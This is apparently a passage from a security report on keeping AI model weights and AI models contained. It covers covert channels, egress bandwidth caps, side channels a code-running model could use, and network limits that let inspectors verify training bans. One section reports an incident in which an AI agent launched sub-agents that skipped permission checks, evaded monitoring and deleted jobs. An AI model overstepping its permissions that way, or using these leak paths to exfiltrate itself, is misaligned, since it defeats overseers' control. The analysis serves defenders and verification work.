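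The manufacturers' reply also does not cover every attack. Part of the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), which was under embargo until May 2026, needs no physical access. Using software alone, Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which the first AMD processors with this protection derive their attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can forge a valid statement for any version of the chip's internal software, including versions AMD released to fix earlier flaws. A hostile host with full control of its own software is the attacker this technology was designed to stop. The finding applies to one generation of chips, and a careful customer can refuse attestations from that generation.

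AMD has narrowed its exclusion slightly since the BadRAM attack, which exploited one kind of tampering with memory modules. Asad and colleagues report that current AMD processors check for this tampering at start-up and include the result in the attestation.

Physical attacks matter less when the suspected attacker is the model, because it cannot insert a device into a memory slot unless it controls a robot or a person does it on the model's behalf. But a model that can run its own code, as most AI agents routinely do, could use timing, Rowhammer and speculative execution attacks.

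### Circuits that used overlooked physics

The people in these cases were all looking for a way around the rules. Two experiments at the University of Sussex suggest that an automated search can find one even if it has no built-in knowledge of physics and was not designed to look for one.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit in a 100-cell corner of a chip that software can reconfigure. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. The algorithm started with 50 random designs, tested each on the real chip, and repeatedly bred new designs from the better ones with small random changes. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components, but the circuit had neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and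 many people thought the task impossible.

After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the circuit performed the task perfectly. Thompson found that it needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a fixed value. He suggested that they acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic effects on neighbouring cells. The chip's designers had intended every cell to do digital logic, and if the cells did only that, the unconnected ones could not affect the output.

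The second experiment produced circuits that depended on nearby equipment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating, because they picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. One set of working oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers simulated the successful circuits, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulations did not oscillate. The researchers could not model whatever made the circuits work, even though they had working circuits to examine.

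The two experiments show that an isolation argument cannot rely on the attacker's ignorance of a path, because trial and error can use a path that nobody understands. They do not show that a contained program would stumble on a way out. The algorithms could rearrange the hardware directly, whereas a program on an ordinary processor cannot rewire it. They also received a score after every trial, about 250,000 of them in Thompson's case, while a program sending signals out of a sealed room gets no score unless somebody answers. The circuits were also fragile. When Thompson moved his best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

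In all of these cases, from the Dutch screens to the evolved radio, information or influence travelled through a part of the machine that the abstract model omitted. None of them violated a law of physics. An argument about the model, even a proof, therefore does not cover that path. Defenders add each discovered path to the model, but newer hardware is sometimes more vulnerable. Denser memory made Rowhammer easier, and Intel's move to protect more memory reopened an attack that its older design had resisted.

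### What shielding and distance achieve

Isolation need not be perfect to be useful, and against radio leaks engineers can measure it. They count losses in decibels, where 10 decibels is a tenfold cut in power, 20 a hundredfold and 60 a millionfold. In open space, an eavesdropper who moves ten times further away loses 20 decibels. Markus Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), used such figures to work out how weak a screen's emissions have to be. With everything in decibels, his formula amounts to:

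signal above noise = emission + aerial gain + processing gain − distance loss − wall loss − background noise − receiver noise

In one example, an eavesdropper tries to read a screen from 30 metres away. The signal is 30 decibels weaker there than at one metre, and walls weaken it by another 5. A group of antennas small enough to hide in a van gives her a gain of 16 decibels. Because the screen redraws the same picture many times a second, she can also average 32 copies to reduce noise, which gains another 15. Together, these methods recover 31 of the 35 decibels lost to distance and walls.

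The rest of the protection has to come from weaker emissions or from shielding. Kuhn calculates that emissions should be 61 decibels below what civilian interference rules allow, or about a million times weaker. Few office machines come close to that, but a shielded room that absorbs 60 decibels would make up the difference. To stop an eavesdropper just outside the wall, the room would need to absorb 100 decibels, which is what the NSA specifies for its shielded enclosures. An inspector can measure these reductions, and they work whatever software is running inside.

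The calculation combines a reliable measurement of the loss with a less certain judgement about the eavesdropper. Kuhn assumes that she will give up if she sees nothing after averaging 32 copies of the screen image, which gains her 15 decibels. Averaging 1,024 copies would gain her 30 decibels and require the screen to stay unchanged for about 12 seconds. Kuhn also notes that carefully encoded broadcasts by malicious software might be easier to pick up than accidental ones. His figures do not cover sound or slow magnetic fields.

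Radio eavesdropping seems rare. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* reports few published cases in which an attacker gained anything from it, although successful attackers have little reason to publish. A developer who relies on a shielded room can leave a generous margin, say 100 decibels of shielding where the calculation calls for 60, and test the finished room with the doors shut and the cables in place. The developer can then claim that radio signals in the tested range leave the room at less than a stated strength. To claim that nothing leaves the room, the developer would have to list every other path.

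## Limits on how fast data can leave

A developer who cannot show that nothing leaves a computer may still be able to show that data leaves it slowly. The cap is then a number of bits per second instead of zero, and the requirement is the number of bits a thief needs. The theft takes at least

time = bits needed ÷ bits per second

The table applies this to three secrets: a 256-bit key, a 5,000-word document (about 30 kilobytes), and one terabyte of model weights (8 × 10¹² bits).

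| Speed | 256-bit key | 5,000-word document | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | under a thousandth of a second | 0.03 seconds | 12 days |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 40 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 2.8 days | 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 28 days | 2.5 million years |

A megabyte per second is very slow for a data centre. The other speeds come from a 1980s American military standard for computers that held classified information. At any of those speeds, copying out the weights would take longer than anyone will want them, but a cryptographic key could be copied out in less than an hour.

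### The confinement problem

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described what he called the confinement problem. A customer runs somebody else's program on her confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's author. The operating system can stop the program from writing files or sending messages, but the program can still affect things that other programs observe, such as how busy the computer is. A path that carries data out this way is called a covert channel. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) traces the idea to Lampson.

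Virgil Gligor, the guide's main author, uses shared memory as an example. If two programs draw on one pool of memory, whether one program's requests succeed reveals something about how much the other has taken. A program with access to a secret can therefore signal it to one that should not have it. Designers can close this channel by giving each program a fixed share in advance, but then neither program can use memory the other has left idle.

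An AI developer can face an awkward form of Lampson's problem, in which the untrusted program is also the secret she wants to protect.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging the security of computers. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* divides covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program changes something stored and another program reads it, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program alters how quickly the computer responds to another program.

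The department set thresholds for covert channels rather than asking designers to close them all, because measures that slow a covert channel often slow the computer for its proper users too. It classed rates above 100 bits per second as "high" because many terminals ran at about that rate, and it thought a computer that could leak data as fast as a common device normally produced output should not be called secure. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the computer was also supposed to log any use of a channel faster than one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect a serious leak.

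The book chose 100 bits per second by comparison with the equipment of the day, and 1 bit per second because lower rates were hard to achieve, so neither number depends on the size of a secret. The rules also had gaps. According to Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, the book put no restrictions on covert channels in class B1, its lowest class for computers holding several levels of secrets, and none on timing channels in the next class up. The highest class required formal methods for finding channels, but those methods tended to miss timing channels.

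### How much a channel can carry

Applying a threshold requires an estimate of how fast the channel is. In 1948, Claude Shannon defined the capacity of a noisy channel as the highest average rate at which information can get through with errors as rare as the sender likes. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, applied this definition to computers, treating the untrusted program's actions as the channel's input, what the spy sees as its output, and everyone else's actions as a source of noise.

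His example is a machine that displays 0 or 1 and flips whenever any user gives a command. The untrusted program sends a bit by giving a command or staying silent, while a third user gives commands for reasons of her own. If the spy knows how many commands the third user gave, she can allow for them, and she learns one full bit each time she looks at the display. If that number is as likely to be odd as even and she knows nothing about it, the display tells her nothing. Writing q for the probability that the number is even, Millen obtains

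capacity = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per look

The capacity is 0.53 bits per look at q = 0.9 and 0.19 bits per look at q = 0.75. An analyst can multiply the capacity by the number of looks per second and compare the resulting rate, in bits per second, with the threshold.

The capacity of one simple machine can therefore be anything from zero to one bit per look, depending on what the analyst assumes about users not involved in the leak. Millen warns that figures for real systems will vary widely for the same reason. The cautious assumption is that the spy knows or controls what the other users do. That assumption suits AI systems because a developer who relies on noise from other users would have to be sure that none of them is another copy of the same model.

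The National Computer Security Center's guide asked analysts to find each channel's maximum attainable speed. It lists noise, delays, the sender's encoding and the combined use of several channels among the factors that affect this speed. A threshold applied to each channel separately may not limit their combined speed. A hundred channels at 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable under the Orange Book, but together they could carry 90 bits per second.

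The cap on how fast data can leave through covert channels is hard to find, because it is a total over every channel in the computer and analysts can add up only the ones they know about.

### Short secrets

Proctor and Neumann thought the thresholds addressed the wrong question. They doubted that many security officers care how quickly a secret leaks rather than whether it leaks. If noise cuts a channel of one bit per second to a millionth of that rate, a spy can still get the answer to one yes-or-no question in about twelve days. In another of their examples, a channel delivers one bit every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. If the answer is sent repeatedly, the spy can take the majority and be 99 per cent sure of it after about five hours.

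In 1994, Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang strengthened the objection by pointing out that even a channel with zero capacity can leak a short message. Capacity is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to short messages. Suppose a channel takes two seconds to send its first bit, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its average speed falls towards zero as the message grows, so its capacity is zero, but it delivers the first eight bits in eight and a half minutes. Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers also set a limit for short messages that accounts for the message's length, the time it takes to send and how accurately it arrives.

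AI companies have many short secrets, including keys, passwords and ideas that make training more efficient. RAND, an American research institute, considers these ideas harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but the ideas are in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND estimates that such ideas roughly triple effective computing power each year. A 5,000-word description of a training method would take less than three days to send at 1 bit per second, a rate the Orange Book accepts.

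Proctor and Neumann concede that a slow leak is tolerable if the secret will expire before it gets out. They were thinking of tactical military information, but model weights fit the exception well, since they are large and lose much of their value when better models appear. A speed limit therefore suits weights better than it suited most of the secrets for which the Orange Book set its thresholds.

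### Outbound limits on model weights

The amount of data that leaves a data centre limits how much of a model's weights a thief can steal. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) write in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything, whatever the method of attack. This is a hard limit because B bits can distinguish at most 2ᴮ possibilities, and it holds even if the thief controls every computer inside.

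In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. They were part of a package of more than 100 security controls that came with its model Claude Opus 4. The weights are so large that copying them out would cause unusual traffic, which security systems could then block. The company expected to set the limits low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. In the full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it conceded that its first version of the whole package "will almost certainly not be perfect".

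So the aim was to gain time for detection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this by supposing that the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day. A theft that lasts T days then goes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

If the chance of detection is 5 per cent each day, a theft that takes 12 days succeeds 54 per cent of the time. If the data rate limit is ten times lower, the theft takes 120 days and succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time. But if the slower theft is also only a tenth as likely to be detected each day, its chance of success returns to about 55 per cent. Slowing a theft is therefore most useful when the limit is tight, because the thief then has to displace ordinary traffic, which customers may notice.

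The extra time is also useless without monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, highlights an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out because one of them deleted many jobs. Nobody stole any weights, and Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

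Anthropic's later statements about the control are modest. It said in its February 2026 risk report that the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", and repeated this in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Neither description gives a speed, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also said in both reports that its security does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. According to rud.is, the August report still lists the outbound limits among ten main controls, but the public version blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which.

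Anthropic has also been considering full isolation. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in May 2026 that early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, the company had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the lost productivity. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

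### The rate cap in the SL5 Standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed level of protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers the preparations that take longest, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the project behind the draft, current best practices at AI companies fall short of SL5.

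In the draft, weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Unlike Anthropic's control, which is meant to give defenders time to notice a theft, this limit is meant to work "even if attempts go undetected". In 1992, Proctor and Neumann recommended a similar separation, with separate processors for each level of secrecy, because they thought a processor shared between levels could not be both practical and secure.

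Thiergart and colleagues say each company should set its own speed limit, based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. Suppose a one-terabyte model will be worth stealing for two years. To keep the whole file from leaving in that time, the company has to hold outbound traffic below about 16 kilobytes per second. That still allows 1.4 gigabytes a day, or about 45,000 documents of 5,000 words, which would be enough for a research group but not for a popular chatbot.

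The draft states that this approach assumes the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the company needs other controls. The assumption is reasonable for the draft's main case, a company whose models do AI research internally. To keep the outputs small, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the company combine results before sending them, remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, or send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out. Removing the reasoning saves a lot of bandwidth, but anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning then has to do so inside the enclave.

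The cap is a problem for companies that train one model across several sites. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and the draft forbids network connections between enclaves. Companies have to use encrypted disks or similar media for any transfer too large for the limit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may make such training infeasible and list the problem among their open questions.

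### How much a thief needs

A thief needs to take only the least information that would give her the model's abilities, given what she already has. The calculations so far use the size of the whole file for convenience, which can greatly overstate this requirement. Brown and colleagues found that weights can be made many times smaller with little loss of ability if the recipient spends computing power restoring them. If a tenth of a terabyte is enough, the 12-day transfer at 1 megabyte per second takes about 28 hours, and the limit meant to last two years lasts ten weeks.

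Nobody has proved how little data would have to leave for a model to be stolen, so any figure is an estimate, and better compression can only lower it. A company can allow for this by leaving a large margin, which is easier when the model is large. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of frontier models at hundreds of gigabytes or more, while Anthropic refers to several terabytes. The margin will also shrink if developers learn to get the same abilities from smaller models.

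A thief may not need the weights, because she can train another model on the original's answers, a practice known as distillation. The copy is usually weaker, but it may be good enough for her purpose. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and brings a real improvement on tasks the company considers high-risk. At 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would fill one gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the weights in the example. An outbound limit does not stop this, because the answers leave as part of the ordinary service.

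To make its models harder to copy, Anthropic shortens or paraphrases much of the reasoning-like text that outsiders would otherwise see. It tested this defence by training models on the altered transcripts. The gain from copying fell clearly on coding and hacking tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them. It also expects that closing routes such as distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

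### Room for ordinary service

A public service needs a much higher limit than a research enclave. If each user receives 5,000 words a day, 33 million users together receive a terabyte a day. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would serve fewer than 3 million of them. Serving all 33 million would take about 12 megabytes per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte of weights in a day. A thief could hardly use the whole link without customers noticing, but could send out the weights in 100 days using 1 per cent of it.

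Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that the data an AI company's most powerful model sends out over its whole life will probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. If the total is 1,000 times the model's size, a thief needs a thousandth of that traffic to steal the model. Theft is therefore still possible under an upload limit that just fits the traffic, but the thief has to control a noticeable share of the output for a long time.

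The developer can lower the limit by compressing the legitimate text. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, so a computer can use short codes for likely words and longer ones for unlikely words. With a model adapted to the topic, Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing any information. At that ratio, the service for 33 million users would need about 1.2 megabytes per second. However, both ends have to run the same model and get exactly the same numbers, and small differences between computers can make the message unreadable.

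Rinberg and colleagues also tested a method in which a large model sends only yes-or-no answers. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempted a problem and wrote ten questions about its solution. Claude Opus, a larger model, answered them, and Haiku used the answers to revise its work. Only ten bits per problem had to leave Opus. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, this corrected 23 to 72 per cent of Haiku's answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

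Those percentages overstate how much information the ten bits carried. In a control experiment, Haiku often did nearly as well by answering its own questions. On school mathematics problems, it corrected 19 per cent of its mistakes alone and 23 per cent with Opus's answers. On programming problems the figures were 36 and 38 per cent, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better without Opus. Opus was also given the correct solution, which it would not have in real use. Lossless compression is therefore the more dependable way to lower a limit.

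Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief with access to a model can use the same compression methods to get more proprietary information out per bit.

### Links the limit does not cover

The bound of 10 gigabytes in, 10 gigabytes out applies only if the limit covers every link. A company that keeps copies of the weights in several places needs a limit at each, and a thief's total speed can be the sum of those limits. A thief who copied a different part of the file from each of ten sites, at 1 megabyte per second per site, would have the whole terabyte in about 28 hours. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through three other companies' cloud platforms as well as its own service. According to rud.is's description of the August report, security varies between the providers whose computers Anthropic uses.

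What enforces the limit also matters. An attacker who controls the computer that runs a software limit may be able to raise it, which is a good reason to put the limit in hardware, as Thiergart and colleagues do. But a hardware limit that counts bytes still misses information encoded in the timing of those bytes, so timing channels remain possible. A slow timing channel could carry a key, though not a terabyte of weights. The byte count also misses leaks by radio, heat or power.

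A network limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. The SL5 draft therefore requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that hold its protected systems. The encrypted disks that carry large transfers between enclaves need separate protection, because a thief who takes one already has the encrypted data and needs only the 256-bit key to read it. To protect keys, Thiergart and colleagues rely on chips that prevent the host computer from reading them and on a rule that two people approve sensitive operations. A developer who uses such disks has to justify these key protections in the safety case, because even a network capped at 1 bit per second could leak the key in about four minutes.

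## Network limits that separate training from inference

A cap on network traffic can also help a developer show outsiders what its chips are doing. Suppose two countries agree to stop training new large models but keep using the ones they have. An inspector can't easily check this by reading the software, because the code and weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets, but she can inspect the cables. Training a large model takes constant heavy traffic between groups of chips, while inference (running a finished model to answer users) takes very little. If the links between the groups are too slow for training, she has some reason to believe that nobody is training a new model on those chips.

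The cap must be below what training needs, but it must also be above what legitimate inference needs, or the chips would be useless. The proposal therefore works only while the gap between the two is wide.

### Pods with slow links

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips, divided into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. At every step, each group processes its own share of the training text and calculates a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to change each weight. The groups then average their gradients before the next step so that their copies stay identical. A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so the groups have to exchange a huge amount of data at every step. During inference, a group can answer a user without data from the other groups.

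In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND introduced the idea of exploiting this difference, under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed set as a pod of chips that can connect at high speed only to one another. Links out of the pod are very slow, and the chips stop working if they detect tampering.

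Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted this to chips already in use. The operator would equip each pod with networking hardware that has a physical switch between a normal speed, such as 50 gigabytes per second, and a very low one. Inspectors would check the switch with cameras and random visits, and a metal enclosure around the pod would block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart suggested pods of about 128 chips, enough to serve a large model efficiently. They thought such a system could be ready within two years.

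### The size of the gap

In July 2026 Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin published an estimate and a small experiment through MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their estimate concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes. A group has to send and receive that much at every step, and they assume a step takes about ten seconds:

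training: 2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

For inference, they consider a group of 72 chips, each of which handles up to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at two bytes per token:

inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

They round these to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, a gap of 100,000 times.

The training figure assumes that the groups exchange complete gradients after every step, but not all training methods require this. Scher and Thiergart made a similar estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. They then allowed for published methods that use less traffic by assuming that the groups could exchange updates 100 times less often and make each update 100 times smaller. The table compares the results with their proposed cap of 125 kilobytes per second in each direction.

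| Activity of one 128-chip pod | Traffic each way, per second | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Training, exchange at every step | 131 gigabytes | 1 million |
| Training, exchange every 100 steps | 1.3 gigabytes | 10,000 |
| Training, exchange every 100 steps with 100-fold compression | 13 megabytes | 100 |
| Inference | 85 kilobytes | 0.7 |

A 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic cuts the margin over inference from a million to about a hundred. Scher and Thiergart warn that this adjustment is a large source of error, since they multiplied results from separate experiments and the compression result came from adjusting existing models. The same reduction would bring DeepSeek-R1's training traffic down to about 13 megabytes per second each way, only ten times its inference traffic. Scher and Thiergart expect that text compression could shrink a token from two bytes to less than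 one bit, which could widen the gap again.

A cap this low also makes loading a model slow. Llama would take about 75 days at 125 kilobytes per second. Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the files could first go to a server the inspector trusts, which would confirm that they are an approved model.

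### An experiment with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two computers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between the computers. They trained two existing language models further as the forbidden activity, one of them an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and ran models that generate text, images and short videos as the permitted activity.

In one comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second and text inference about 10 kilobytes per second, a 100,000-fold difference. Other training runs reached 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, and all the inference stayed below it once the models had loaded. Image inference came closest, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes per second at one picture every two seconds. A busier image service on the same machines could therefore exceed the limit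 without training anything.

They then took the role of a developer trying to train with less traffic, using a published method called DiLoCo, in which the computers exchange updates only occasionally. With one exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run easily, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

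Detecting a training run is easier than preventing one. At a hard cap of 1 megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take nearly four months to send, but 100 gigabytes only about 28 hours. Under DiLoCo, each computer trained the entire model by itself between exchanges, so either could have done all the work alone in roughly twice the time. A test with two computers can show whether an alarm goes off, but not whether a cap would make a large training run impractical.

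Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that commercial systems use far more chips and much larger models, and divide the work in more complicated ways. Their monitor was software on the inspected party's own machines, which makes it "trivially spoofable". They mention hardware attestation as a stronger option, but the operator owns the machines and can open them, and the TEE.fail attack works under those conditions. A separate device that inspectors control would provide better evidence. Amodo, another group working on verification, has built a prototype that limits traffic with dedicated network processors.

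### Training with less communication

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo in 2023 so that distant data centres could train one model together. Each site starts with the same weights, trains alone for a set number of steps, H, and then sends the difference between its starting and current weights. The system averages these differences, updates the shared model with the average, and sends it back for the next round. Because the sites exchange updates once every H steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of H.

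*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that less frequent exchange (a larger H) gives a worse model, because the copies drift further apart before they are averaged. In early experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million weights did about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than usual with 125 steps and worse again with 500.

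By April 2026, the method worked on larger models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, matched the quality of standard training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. They divided each model into 24 pieces and exchanged one piece at every step, in rotation. They also reduced the numbers in each update from 16 bits to 4 with almost no loss of quality. With 2 bits, the model's error on new text rose by 32 per cent, and with 1 bit by 83 per cent.

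Douillard (2026) reports in the announcement accompanying *Decoupled DiLoCo* that simulated training across eight data centres needed about 105 megabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 25 gigabytes per second for the conventional method. The team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 250 to 625 megabytes per second, which existing connections between data centres can often provide. This took less than a twentieth of the time conventional synchronisation would have needed.

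Published work has cut the traffic that training needs by a factor of about 240, with little or no loss of quality. That is far short of the factor of 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart allowed for, and 105 megabytes per second is still about a hundred times the limit in the MIRI experiment. A frontier model would need more, since its updates are larger. But Google's researchers wanted to train efficiently over links they could easily get, so they had no reason to find the minimum traffic needed.

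Computers training a model over the ordinary internet can communicate infrequently. Those training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). But these projects remain small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the largest had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI adds that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this gap staying wide.

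Another way to estimate the requirement is from how accurately each update has to arrive. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, studied this by simulating training over long-distance optical fibre. A tiny network of 22,000 weights, trained until it stopped improving, needed about 5 bits per number. A language model with 70 million weights worked with 1 bit, but only early in training, and the same 1-bit code failed on the fully trained tiny network. Reddy concludes that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits and that the experiments do not narrow this range.

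According to Shannon's theory of communication, sending numbers as accurately as Reddy's tiny network needed takes at least 2.9 bits per number. The simulation sent 5.25. The minimum follows mathematically from Reddy's assumption about how the numbers are distributed and from the required accuracy, which comes from one small experiment. Nobody has proved how accurate the updates to a large model must be, or how often the groups must exchange them.

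### A physical cap on a changing requirement

Engineers can build a link that carries no more than 125 kilobytes per second whatever software is running, and inspectors can test it. They also have to make sure that no other link exists, and isolating any computer is difficult. The link's limit can be firm, but the bandwidth needed for training is only an estimate based on current methods, and researchers keep finding methods that need less. Many of them do so for ordinary commercial reasons, so the gap between the limit and what training needs would shrink even if nobody wanted to break an agreement.

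Scher and Thiergart checked one very different method, in which each pod holds a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next pod. At their cap, this method would process about 12 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama's actual training processed 2.6 million per second. They think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between training and inference entirely, but they expect inspectors to have to change the limits over time.

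Even a perfect cap on the links between pods can slow training only by a limited factor, because a pod with no outside link can still train on its own. Meta divided each batch of Llama's training text among 128 pods, so a single pod would need 128 times as long as the whole cluster, and no cap could slow the work by more than that. This is just enough for the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want, but a run that needed only ten pods could be slowed at most tenfold. As chips get faster, each pod can also do more, so inspectors would have to limit the size of pods as well as the speed of the links.

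The argument also assumes that a developer who wants a more capable model has to train one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Developers can also train only a small set of added weights, which makes the updates much smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method and say the limits may not work against such methods. This gap is serious because DeepSeek made R1 itself by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model. An agreement that relied on network limits might prevent developers from training new models of R1's size while allowing large improvements to existing ones.

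Inspectors could close some of this gap with network taps, which record the data passing between the chips as well as the amount. They could then rerun some of the recorded requests on a separate computer and check that the answers match. However, taps would reveal much more about the developer's business than a simple speed limit does, and privacy is one of the main advantages of such a limit.

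## The speed of light and the location of AI chips

An inspector has to know where two pods of chips are before she can check the cables between them. Attestation does not establish their location, but timing their replies can help her narrow it down without entering the building. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. US lawmakers want to know whether exported AI chips have ended up in China, and several researchers have proposed using this method to find out.

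### Distance bounding

Stefan Brands and David Chaum worked out the method in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). A verifier sends a random challenge, starts a clock and stops it when the correct reply arrives. If the round trip takes time t, the responder is no further away than

d = ct ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The challenge has to be fresh and unpredictable, or a distant responder could send her reply before the challenge reached her.

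In Brands and Chaum's design, the verifier sends one bit at a time, and the responder immediately combines it with a secret bit that she fixed in advance. If she answers early, she has to guess the verifier's bit and is right half the time, so over 20 rounds her chance of guessing every bit correctly is less than one in a million. She signs the whole exchange only after the timed part ends, because signatures take time to compute and any computing during the timed part would loosen the bound.

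A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the responder within 1,500 kilometres of the verifier, and that is a hard limit. Most long-distance data travels through glass fibre, in which light moves at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply came through fibre, the responder is within 1,000 kilometres. The smaller limit is more useful, but it is an estimate, because it assumes that no faster link was used. Radio and laser links through air run at almost the full speed of light, and share traders have used microwave links between Chicago and New York for years because they are faster than fibre. If the verifier also subtracts the time she thinks the responder spent computing, she adds a second estimate, since a responder that computed faster could be further away.

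### Car keys and payment cards

A car with keyless entry sends out a weak radio challenge and unlocks if the key gives the right cryptographic answer. Carmakers once did not time the answer. They assumed that a key able to receive the challenge must be within a metre or two. In 2011 Aurélien Francillon, Boris Danev and Srdjan Čapkun at ETH Zurich showed that this assumption fails when equipment relays signals between the car and a distant key. The relay worked on ten models from eight manufacturers without breaking any cryptography.

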